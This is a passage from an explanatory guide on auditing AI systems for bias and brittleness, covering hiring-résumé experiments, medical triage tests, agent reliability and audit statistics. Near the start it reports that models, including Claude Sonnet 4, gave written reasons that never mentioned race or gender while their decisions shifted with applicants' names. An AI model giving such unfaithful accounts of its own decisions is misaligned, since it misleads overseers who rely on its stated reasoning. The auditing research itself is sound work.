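Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither check found any mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude Sonnet 4 in a setting where it accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name and pronouns had reversed its decision on 63 résumés, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender in any of them. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams"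 because her military IT experience was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

Removing names didn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown or Emory). The four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, by an average of up to 7.6 points.

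A college also suggests prestige and region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. To get better evidence, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented cases to find the pattern of activity inside the models that distinguished Black from White applicants. They shifted that activity to the midpoint between the two groups while the models read each résumé. The college gap mostly disappeared, which suggests that the models had been treating the college as a sign of race.

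Even these probes don't fully reproduce a real hiring process, because they covered one field of work and typically left out a detailed job description. Many hiring systems also work in stages, with one model summarising the résumé and a person or another model judging the summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that the evaluative wording of such summaries varies with the applicant's name and that the variation carries through to later decisions. An auditor who sends résumés straight to the final stage would miss this effect. Realistic probes may also be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

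### Questions that create a preference

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, encountered the opposite problem. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. One version had no ethnic cues. The other 30 used community work, activities and interests to suggest that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. Nine open-weight models then made 41,717 pairwise comparisons of the résumés, under instructions that forbade, allowed or encouraged ties.

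When the models had to choose, résumés compared with an Anglo version had a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, less than half the four-fifths threshold. Seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when allowed to, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared.

Forced choices exaggerate small differences because one applicant's win is the other's loss, so a modest difference from any source can look like severe adverse impact. If one group wins a share *p* of its contests against another, the ratio between their success rates is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is below 0.8 whenever *p* is below 44.4%. A ratio of 0.39 corresponds to winning about 28 contests in 100.

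The order of the applicants is one source of distortion. When forced to choose, the models Chen and Xiao tested overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first, much as the models in the nursing audit kept choosing "Candidate A". Suppose a model picks the first of two equal résumés 80% of the time. If the auditor always puts the White-named applicant first, the model will seem to favour White applicants by 60 percentage points. Running every pair in both orders cancels this effect, but when the model picks the first résumé both times, each applicant wins once and the auditor learns nothing about how the model weighs the résumés' content.

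Swapping the order doesn't remove the models' preference for fuller documents. In many comparisons, one résumé had an additional-information section and the other did not. When forced to choose, the models picked the fuller résumé 59% to 63% of the time if the section carried ethnic cues, and 65% of the time if it was neutral. Most of the effect comes from having the section, but an auditor who saw only the figures for ethnic cues might conclude that the models reward signs of ethnic background.

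*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés for jobs in Singapore. The researchers signalled ethnicity and gender through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, and compared each version with a résumé that had no such section. They presented each pair in both orders and allowed ties. Win rates still differed from an even split by about 10 points on average, but a preference for fuller documents could account for some of that difference.

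The section's presence is a poor explanation for the gap between groups, because every group's version included it. The gap between the best- and worst-placed groups averaged 6.5 points, and Chinese men were most often at the top. In a smaller test where the résumés differed only in the stated language, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often with all four models tested.

Tan and colleagues also had the models score each résumé separately. The 41 versions for each job were equally qualified, so all of them should have shared the top score, but on average a group reached it for only about 30% of jobs. The gap between the best- and worst-placed groups was 6.3 points, almost the same as in the head-to-head comparisons. Indian applicants did worst in the comparisons, while Malay women did worst in the scoring. Asking for a brief explanation made the average results slightly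 worse in both formats, but the effect varied by model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of a gender gap can also depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description.

A high rate of ties doesn't prove that a model is fair. Chen and Xiao found that any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. But most of their models also recommended every applicant for the shortlist, so that part of the test could not detect a gap in those models. An employer with ten interview slots and forty equally rated applicants also has to break the tie. If the hiring system does this by list order or a forced comparison, the artefact can affect who gets an interview. The auditor should therefore use the same format as the deployed system.

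### What a name signals

Even a realistic test case with a fair question does not show what the model reacted to in the name. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 44,170 ratings of 600 full names from 4,026 people in the United States. Respondents thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. They were also about 20 percentage points less likely to think that someone with a Hispanic name was a citizen.

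Names used to signal race can also signal class and citizenship. Crabtree and colleagues point out that whether this spoils an experiment depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of race alone needs names that give similar impressions of class and citizenship. One who wants to know how applicants actually fare may prefer names that carry all of these signals, because race and class work together in real discrimination.

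These are human impressions, and a model may respond differently, including to details no recruiter would notice. Keita and colleagues cite evidence that results can change with the number of *tokens* (the fragments into which a model breaks text) in a name. Titles also carry extra information, such as "Mrs.", which reveals that a woman is married, although in their own experiment this affected salary estimates only in GPT-3.5.

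Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that sex and race are not separate traits that an analyst can change while holding everything else fixed. Choosing better names for test cases doesn't answer this objection. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap vanished within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A standard causal analysis draws one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission, then treats only the second as discrimination.

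That analysis works only if each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, so that someone could change one without changing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say this misunderstands what sex is, because many of its supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. Those meanings, they argue, make sex discrimination wrong in a way that arbitrary dislike of a physical feature would not be. They think the same mistake affects most interpretations of the classic audit study.

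Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, had already applied this reasoning to the law. Calling an act discriminatory condemns it as well as describing it. Showing that the outcome would have been different for someone of another race therefore can't establish whether the act was discriminatory without an account of what the racial category means and what fairness requires.

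Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that many of these experiments don't try to change anyone's race. They change a signal through which race influences a decision, which an experimenter can clearly do. But Weinberger concedes that whether a cue counts as a signal *for race* is partly a sociological and moral question. The answer also matters in court. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that researchers commonly define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and equate it with disparate treatment. If the two are equivalent, such studies could establish or discredit a legal claim.

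For an audit of software, the reply implies that if a model advances the same résumé less often under one set of names than another, the difference is a fact about the model, whatever race turns out to be. This conclusion is useful but narrow. To call the difference racial discrimination, the auditor also has to argue that the names stand for race in this setting and that the employer has no legitimate reason to respond to them. That argument is easy to make for a first name but harder for "Robotics Club", which Tan and colleagues used as a male cue but acknowledge could also indicate a relevant skill.

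### Replaying real decisions

One way to get realistic probes is to stop inventing them and replay real applications, altering the features that may stand in for a protected group. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, sets out a version of this for systems that score applicants:

1. Sort the inputs into qualifications and *proxies*, meaning protected attributes and features closely tied to them.
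2. Send the original application, *x*, and record its score, s(x).
3. Set every proxy to the value for the group with the higher success rate, leave the qualifications alone, and send this version, x′.
4. Calculate the shift, Δ = s(x) − s(x′), and flag the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

In one example, the system gave an applicant a score of 28.1 and rejected her. With the proxies neutralised, she scored 66.3, enough to advance. The procedure estimates that the proxies contributed 9.8 points for sex, 7.2 for age and 4.5 for race. These estimates account for little more than half of the shift because they come from a simplified linear copy of the system. The flag is more reliable because it depends only on the two real scores.

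Barach had no access to a commercial hiring system and trained stand-ins on public data. In the main test, US census records served as the applicants, and a high income counted as being advanced. Neutralising the proxies changed 8.0% of decisions, and 0.9% of all decisions changed from rejection to acceptance. Reviewing the 5% of cases with the largest shifts found 55% of the applicants whose rejections were reversed, while choosing cases by group membership found 6%. That would save a human reviewer a lot of work. But the procedure itself defines these applicants as the ones who were harmed, so the comparison doesn't show how much discrimination it would miss.

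The test would miss any proxy the auditor did not list. If a system penalises applicants for their postcode and the auditor has classed postcode as neutral, the shift is zero and the decision appears unbiased. In Barach's own results, correcting every flagged decision raised the selection-rate ratio from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race, but left both far below 0.8. The remaining disparity came through education and working hours, which he had counted as qualifications although they were correlated with sex and race.

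An earlier proposal tried to learn the proxies from data. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, train a second model to guess a person's protected group from the same inputs. For each live decision, they calculate how strongly each input affects that guess and how strongly it affects the decision, multiply the two, and add up the results:

PS(x) = Σ |∂A/∂xᵢ| · |∂F/∂xᵢ|

Here *F* is the model that makes the decision, *A* is the model that predicts the person's group, and *xᵢ* is one input. A high total means the decision depends heavily on inputs that also reveal the person's group, and the system can flag the decision before anyone acts on it. The auditor needs data on group membership to train *A*, but not to check each new applicant.

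This method can catch a proxy that no one thought of, as long as the proxy is among the model's inputs. It also raises false alarms, because a legitimate qualification may be correlated with group membership. Most outside auditors can't use it because it requires access to the model's internals, while Barach's method needs only queries. On real data, with fully trained models, Maughan and colleagues' method ranked an unfair decision above a fair one 66% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. These figures are uncertain because Maughan and colleagues had to approximate which decisions were unfair by comparing the model with one trained on more balanced data.

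Both methods were designed for tabular data, but a résumé is mostly prose. Chen and Xiao gave every applicant the same stated language, yet their models identified the intended ethnic background from the rest of the text about 76% of the time. The models were always right with the strongest cues and right between 9% and 69% of the time with the faintest. Neutralising a list of fields would miss cues like these, and deleting the passages that contain them leaves a résumé with less content, which a model may score lower for that reason alone. A replay should therefore substitute each such passage with one of similar length and substance.

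### What an audit report should disclose

Readers can't judge a reported gap, or the absence of one, without knowing how the auditor built and presented the probes.

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, with any text about the employer or how selective to be | Mistral Small 24B's race gap was about six times as large with Meta's details |
| The share of applicants the model advanced | Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted everyone, which made a gap impossible |
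| Whether the model reasoned before answering | In the tests by Karvonen and Marks, reasoning removed Gemini's gap until the prompt demanded selectivity |
| Whether the model scored or compared applicants, and whether it could declare a tie | The ratio of 0.39 appeared only under forced choice |
| The order of the applicants, and how often the first one won | A preference for the first position can pass for a preference between groups |
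| The content and length of the comparison version | Models favoured a résumé with an extra section, even a neutral one |
| Every cue that changed, and what else it may signal | Names also suggest income, education and citizenship |
| In a replay, the features altered and their new values | A proxy left off the list produces no shift |

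## Experiments that make small changes to detect brittleness

The hiring tests described so far assume only that two applicants with the same qualifications should get the same answer, so the auditor doesn't have to know whether either applicant deserved an interview. Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. An auditor can also use it to measure brittleness, by introducing typing errors or changing the layout or tone instead of the names.

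### Testing without an answer key

An ordinary software test needs an *oracle*, some way of telling whether an output is correct. For a system that advises patients, a doctor would have to write the right answer to every test message, and two doctors might disagree. Metamorphic testing replaces the right answer with a *metamorphic relation*, a rule about how the answers to related inputs should compare. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, describe four steps:

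1. Choose an original input, x₁.
2. Alter it in the way the relation specifies, to get x₂.
3. Run the system on both, to get f(x₁) and f(x₂).
4. Check whether the two answers satisfy the relation.

If the relation holds for every correct system, a violation reveals a fault, even though nobody knows which of the two answers is wrong.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted the idea to language software in a method called CheckList. In an *invariance test*, the auditor makes a change that should not affect the answer, so f(x₂) should equal f(x₁). In a *directional test*, the change should affect the answer in a known way. If *u* ranks medical advice by urgency, adding an alarming symptom to a mild case should make u(f(x₂)) greater than u(f(x₁)). Auditors need both tests because a system that gives everyone the same advice passes every invariance test.

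For language systems, this kind of testing began with CheckList. Newer tools often use a language model to write the altered inputs. One such tool, LLMORPH, applies 36 relations across several language tasks, and other researchers covered in the survey by Zheng and colleagues test conversations, computer code and the actions of AI agents. Automation makes it easy to produce thousands of altered inputs, but some of them may not keep the original meaning. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) examines whether an automatic check on meaning makes such tests more valid.

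### Five versions of one message

Suppose a clinic uses an AI service to sort patients' messages into care at home, a routine appointment or same-day care. An auditor writes, "I've had a dull headache since yesterday. Paracetamol helps. Do I need to see someone?" The service recommends care at home. The auditor then sends five more versions of the message.

| Version | What the auditor changes | Expected advice |
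|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing | Care at home, apart from chance variation |
| Typing errors | "a dull haedache since yesteday" | Care at home |
| Formatting | All lower case, with stray line breaks | Care at home |
| Anxious tone | Adds "I'm really worried, though maybe I'm being silly" | Care at home |
| New symptoms | Adds a fever and a neck too stiff to bend | Same-day care |

The last version is the directional test. A headache with fever and a stiff neck can mean meningitis, so a service that still recommends care at home has failed, even if its advice was consistent across the other versions.

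The auditor should also put typing errors into the alarming message about the stiff neck, where the advice can only become less urgent. The advice on the mild message is already at the lowest level of urgency, so it can only become more urgent. An audit that used only mild messages would therefore never catch advice becoming less urgent, which is the more dangerous mistake.

### Why the same message goes in twice

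Suppose the auditor sends each of 200 messages three times, twice as written and once with typing errors. Compared with the first run, the advice changes for 8 messages when they are resent as written and for 30 when they contain typing errors. About 8 of those 30 changes would probably have happened without the errors, so the errors probably account for about 22 changes, or 11% of the messages.

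A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. McNemar's test, used earlier for pairs of applicants, also works here. It compares the number of messages that changed only after typing errors with the number that changed only on the rerun. If no message changed both times, the statistic is (|30 − 8| − 1)²/38, or 11.6, well above the threshold of 3.84. Any overlap makes it larger. But the auditor can't tell which 22 of the 30 changed messages the errors affected.

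A test still needs a rerun when the temperature is set to zero. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used that setting wherever the model allowed it, and agents still often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. One cause is small rounding differences, which can vary with how many other requests the server is handling.

A single rerun is a rough baseline, since a borderline message may get the same advice twice by chance. Running each version several times gives a better baseline. The hiring audit of 14 models had no such baseline.

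### Patient messages with typing errors and dramatic language

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on four models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They started with just over 200 patient messages, some from a Reddit forum and some written by GPT-4 to go with summaries of cancer patients. They altered each message in nine ways, such as adding typing errors to 3% of the characters or inserting exclamations like "wow". They ran every version through each model three times.

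Another program then recorded whether each response advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test or other medical resource. For part of the sample, the researchers could compare this advice with doctors' answers. The table gives the results for managing at home, in percentage points above the level from reruns of the unaltered message.

| Alteration | Advice changed either way | Advice changed to self-care | Changed to self-care wrongly |
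|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic ("colorful") language | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 |
| Uncertain language | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 5.07 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.28 |
| Typing errors | 7.01 | 0.96 (not significant) | 1.79 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.05 |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| All lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 |
| All upper case | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 |

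The paper gives overall figures of 7.31, 4.55 and 4.12 points, although the simple averages of the nine rows are 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6. With either set of figures, the excess shift towards self-care is smaller than press coverage suggested. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reported a rise of 7 to 9 percent in self-care advice for all nine alterations, but the figure of about 7 points covers changes in either direction. Typing errors, for example, made the advice less stable without clearly pushing it towards self-care.

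Gourabathina and colleagues found that overall accuracy on these messages did not change, even though more patients who needed care were told to stay at home.

The alterations also affected men and women differently. Under most alterations, advice on whether to see a clinician changed more for women, and women more often lost a recommendation that they should have kept. Advice on managing at home varied more for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay at home. When the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men. This uneven brittleness amounts to bias, and an auditor who swapped genders only in cleanly typed messages could miss it.

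In a separate test on 1,333 cases, the models had to diagnose the patient from either a written case or a conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average in both formats.

These results need some caution because the smaller Llama model, one of the models under test, also wrote four of the nine alterations and extracted the advice from every response, though the researchers checked its work by hand. An appendix that repeats the experiment at temperature zero is hard to use because change on a rerun is assumed to be zero in the text but listed as 24% in the table. All four models are several generations old, so the figures don't indicate what a clinic's current system would do.

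### Agents and reworded instructions

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 newer models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, as agents that use tools to complete tasks. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests used 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, fragments and typing errors. In separate runs, they made tools fail at random or changed details such as date formats and field names.

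For each kind of change, they divided the agent's success rate under the altered conditions by its original success rate and capped the result at 1:

R = min(altered success rate / original success rate, 1)

Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording lowered scores more, and some models lost much more than others. The newest models were generally only modestly better.

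The researchers also ran each unaltered task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and the overall reliability score improved little over two years in which the models became much more capable. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also distinguishes repeatability from tolerance of rewording and of tool faults, but argues that testing each in isolation gives an incomplete picture because they interact. For example, an agent can be consistent under ideal conditions but unreliable when the wording changes.

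The ratio *R* can hide changes that cancel out. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks with the original wording and 60 with the new wording, it scores 1. But 20 outcomes may have changed, with ten successes becoming failures and ten failures becoming successes. Because *R* is capped at 1, random variation between runs can lower the score but can't raise it above 1, so even a perfectly robust agent will average slightly below 1.

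### Degraded images

For a system that uses a camera, the small changes are often physical, such as fog, low sun or a dirty lens. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when images contain a stated amount of noise. Related tests use blur, fog or changes in lighting.

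The severity of a change matters more for images than for text. Suppose an auditor tests a car's pedestrian detector on street scenes with increasingly thick fog. In light fog, the detector should find the same pedestrians as it does without fog, which makes this an invariance test. In fog too thick for anyone to see the pedestrians, the same answer would be a lucky guess. The detector should report low confidence there so that the car slows down, which calls for a directional test. The auditor therefore has to record results at each level of fog and decide beforehand at which level to switch from the first test to the second.

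The number of altered pixels is a poor measure of severity. As Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, point out, turning a face by five degrees changes the pixels a great deal. They proposed defining tests by quantities that people understand, such as the angle of a face or the lighting. Take a classifier that decides whether someone is wearing glasses, where a negative output means yes and a positive one means no. If *x* is the turned face and *x₀* is the same face seen straight on, the test requires, for every angle below 30 degrees:

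−f(x) · f(x₀) ≤ 0

When both outputs have the same sign, their product is positive and the condition holds. When turning the head flips the answer, the product is negative and the condition fails.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues calculate limits on the output across a whole range of variation instead of trying a sample of angles, which can prove that the answer never flips within that range. To do this, they train the classifier together with a model that generates images, so that both represent a face in the same way. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, their classifier tolerated changes 25% larger than one trained with an earlier pixel-based method, at the same verified accuracy of 88%. For chest X-rays, the increase was 22%.

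A proof covers more than any sample can, but it covers only variations that the image generator has learned to represent, which may not include a cracked lens. An outside auditor with only black-box access can't use this method, but can add simulated fog or glare to real photographs. The auditor should then check some of the results against pictures taken in real fog, because a detector may respond differently to real and simulated fog.

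### What to specify in advance

Owotogbe and colleagues drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led the researchers to add a requirement on components supplied by other companies. Nobody has yet tested the list in real audits, so it is evidence of what practitioners think an audit needs but not of what makes one work. The main items for the triage service might look like this.

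| What to specify | Example for the triage service |
|---|---|
| The claim | Typing errors do not change the advice |
| The system boundary | The whole service, including its spelling correction and any outside model it relies on |
| The conditions | Errors in 3% of characters, in both mild and urgent messages |
| Exclusions, with reasons | Voice messages, because the service does not accept them |
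| The measure | Changes in excess of a rerun, counted separately for more and less urgent advice |
| The acceptance criterion | An excess of at most 2 points, and no urgent message moved to care at home |

Under this criterion, the service in the earlier example fails, with an excess of 11 points. If the auditor had set the limit after seeing the result, the clinic could have argued for a limit of 15. How many messages are needed to support a claim of 2 points is a separate statistical question. Passing would not show that the service is robust to anxious language or lower-case text, because robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend involving experts in the field when planning the tests. Here, doctors would help decide which messages count as urgent and which changes the service should ignore.

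### Who decides which changes should not matter

That last decision is the main difficulty with these tests, because a change that looks harmless may carry information. Zheng and colleagues illustrate invariance with a program that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative, where changing "good" to "excellent" should not affect the label. If the program awarded stars instead, the same change should probably raise the rating.

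Rewording can also make a task easier. In one research task used by Rabanser and colleagues, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of the supposedly equivalent versions names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

Even typing errors may be medically relevant, since suddenly garbled writing can be a sign of a stroke. An anxious tone may reflect the patient's personality or be a symptom. To avoid such problems with gender, Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer, and *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) applied a similar filter. But gender can also matter in less obvious cases. In one example message from the 2025 study, a 55-year-old woman asks about stroke prevention for an irregular heartbeat, and a widely used score for that risk has counted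 being female as a risk factor.

One solution is to use experts' decisions as the standard. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked ten physicians to judge altered and unaltered cases, without showing any physician two versions of the same case. They then looked only at cases where the majority recommendation stayed the same. If the models' advice changed on those cases, the models were reacting to something that had not changed the physicians' majority recommendation.

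On these cases, average accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. MedGemma-27B lost only 1.3 points, but this is not a strong reason to prefer it, because it had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered cases in the full test. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but this is weak evidence of their consistency, because the researchers had kept only cases where the physicians' majority was stable. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altering the messages often made this worse. In the 2025 study, similar alterations had pushed advice towards self-care. An auditor therefore can't assume that brittleness will always lead to too little care or always to too much.

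This experiment needed 7,356 individual judgements, and physicians are still an imperfect standard. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two messages can lead to the same yes-or-no recommendation without being clinically equivalent. Doctors also have biases. If they tend to take anxious patients less seriously, their advice will change with the tone of a message, and the auditor will discard the cases that could have shown the same fault in the model.

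## What a limited number of test cases can prove

The clinic in the triage example allowed typing errors to cause at most 2 points of extra changes in the advice. Whether 200 messages are enough to check this limit depends on chance variation, and other audits need very different numbers of cases because they have different aims. Some audits estimate a quantity, such as the difference in approval rates between men and women. Others look for a *failure mode*, a kind of case that is common enough to matter and on which the system performs below a stated standard. An estimate needs cases that represent the population, but a search for failures works best when the auditor chooses cases where trouble seems likely, which makes the sample unrepresentative.

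### When no case fails

Suppose an auditor draws 300 messages at random from those the clinic received last year, and doctors judge all 300 answers acceptable. The service may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* acceptable answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

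(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 messages produces a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula that works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 1.5%.

The rule covers only failures that somebody notices. When a drug trial reports no harmful effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the clinic's doctors overlook half of the bad answers, the auditor's limit doubles to 2%. The result also applies only to the population sampled, here last year's messages. If the clinic starts serving a new region, the auditor has no limit for the new patients.

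Even within last year's messages, the limit applies to the overall failure rate, not to the rate for each group of patients. Drug-safety specialists also use the rule for groups defined by age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If patients over 80 send 5% of the messages, a random sample of 300 contains only about 15 of theirs. With no failures in those 15, the failure rate for these patients could still be as high as 18%. To lower their limit to 1%, the auditor needs 300 of their messages, which would take a random sample of about 6,000 messages from all patients.

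None of this works for hand-picked cases. An auditor who finds 30 failures in 300 difficult messages can't conclude that the service fails 10% of the time, and one who finds none in 300 textbook messages can't conclude that it fails less than 1% of the time. Auditors can correct for unequal chances of selection if they know how unequal the chances were. For example, if they deliberately draw urgent messages at five times the normal rate, they can count each one a fifth as much in the average. But nobody knows how much more likely an auditor was to pick or invent one message than another, so results from hand-picked and invented cases can't be corrected this way.

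Testing the clinic's 2-point limit takes more cases than the rule of three suggests, because some advice changes even on a plain rerun, as it did for 4% of messages in the earlier example. Suppose typing errors add nothing, so the advice also changes for 4% of the altered messages. The auditor then needs about 500 messages for a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that typing errors add less than 2 points to that rate, and about 1,200 for an 80% chance.

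### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Estimating a gap between two groups of real people takes even more cases. If both approval rates are near 50%, measuring the gap to within 2 points takes a random sample of about 4,800 cases from each group, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 770. Matched pairs and McNemar's test can reduce these numbers, but they can't show whether the system is less accurate for the women who use it than for the men, because those women and men submit different cases.

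With too few cases, the verdict can depend on what the auditor assumes at the start. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which one claim stands until the evidence overturns it. Let *g(f)* be the gap that system *f* produces minus the largest gap allowed, so that the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. The auditor can start from either claim:

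- presumption of compliance: g(f) ≤ 0
- presumption of non-compliance: g(f) > 0

Suppose the limit is 5 points and the auditor estimates a gap of 4, with an error range of 1 to 7. The true gap could be on either side of the limit, so the system passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance. Cen and Alur compare this choice to the burden of proof in law. Presuming non-compliance gives the provider a reason to supply more evidence, which it lacks when doubt works in its favor.

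### Choosing cases that narrow the estimate

More cases would narrow the margin, but queries cost money and providers often limit them. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA), that aims to get more information from each query. BAFA audits systems that give each case a score, such as how likely a comment is to be hateful.

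They measure accuracy by the *AUC*, the chance that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.9 for comments about one group means that the system ranks a hateful comment above a harmless one 90% of the time. The disparity is the difference between two groups' AUCs:

Δ = AUC₀ − AUC₁

BAFA estimates Δ with the help of *surrogates*, small language models that the auditor trains to imitate the audited system. It works in rounds:

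1. Send the system a starting sample that covers both groups, and record its scores.
2. Consider all surrogates that come within a small tolerance *λ* of every score so far, so that |h(xᵢ) − sᵢ| ≤ λ for each case *xᵢ* with score *sᵢ*.
3. Among these, find the surrogate with the largest disparity and the one with the smallest.
4. Find the cases on which those two surrogates disagree most, send them to the system, and return to step 2.

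Suppose that after 50 comments two surrogates both fit all 50 scores, but one implies a disparity of 0.20 and the other 0.04. If they differ mainly on jokes about religion, the auditor should query those next, since the answers will rule out at least one surrogate. The current estimate is the midpoint between the highest and lowest implied disparities, and the auditor stops when those two are close enough together.

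Hartmann and colleagues tried this on two tasks, with about 50,000 texts in each. They compared it with a stratified sample, which draws from each group in proportion to its size. The table shows the average number of queries needed to reach each level of error.

| Task | Error allowed | Stratified sample | Surrogates with a stratified sample | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hateful comments | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
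| Detecting hateful comments | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

The largest reduction is about 41-fold, from 5,956 queries to 144. Most of it comes from using surrogates at all, which cuts the number to 457 before the auditor starts choosing cases. The comments task also suited the method, because the researchers had built the audited system from a relative of the surrogate model and planted a large disparity of about 0.14 in it.

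The biographies are a more realistic test because the audited system was a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, and nobody had planted a bias. Its disparities were only about 0.02 to 0.045. BAFA did worse than ordinary sampling for roughly the first 100 queries, then did better. The results at an error of 0.05 mean little here, since an auditor who reported no disparity without sending any queries would also have been within 0.05.

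A real auditor also has a harder job than these figures suggest. The researchers knew the true disparity, so they could see when the average error first fell below 0.02. An auditor has only the range between the two extreme surrogates. That range contained the true disparity 95% of the time on the comments task but only 33% of the time on the biographies, probably because no small surrogate closely resembles GPT-4.1-mini. The true value was usually not far outside the range, by about 0.01 on average, but that is a lot when the disparity itself may be 0.02. Hartmann and colleagues say that when the surrogate and the audited system differ this much, the range is a working guide that isn't guaranteed to contain the true disparity.

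BAFA also needs a pool of cases for which the auditor already knows both the right answer and the person's group. Because it reduces the number of queries and not the amount of labelling, it helps an auditor who has a large labelled collection and a small query budget, but not a clinic that has to pay doctors to judge every message. Repeatedly training the surrogates also takes a lot of computing time, which Hartmann and colleagues admit conflicts with their aim of making audits affordable for independent groups.

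They would rather report the range than just a pass or fail, and would treat a system as non-compliant only if the whole range is above the legal limit. In Cen and Alur's terms, this is a presumption of compliance.

### Comparing many groups

Measuring every group separately gets expensive as the number of groups grows, and four groups already make six pairs to compare. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, measure the largest gap between any two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

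μ = max over i, j of (rateᵢ − rateⱼ)

Their auditor submits one case from each group at once, and the provider returns only the difference between the two decisions. If the system approves the woman and declines the man, the answer is +1. If it treats them alike, the answer is 0, and the auditor doesn't learn whether it approved both or declined both. The average of these answers is still the gap between the groups. With approval rates of 45% for women and 60% for men, the average is −0.15 however the auditor pairs the cases.

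They use *bias probe* to mean a function that predicts these differences, not an invented case. Their algorithm, ALeBi, keeps every such function that fits the answers so far and submits a new set of cases only if the remaining functions disagree about it. As with BAFA, the auditor avoids queries whose answers are already settled.

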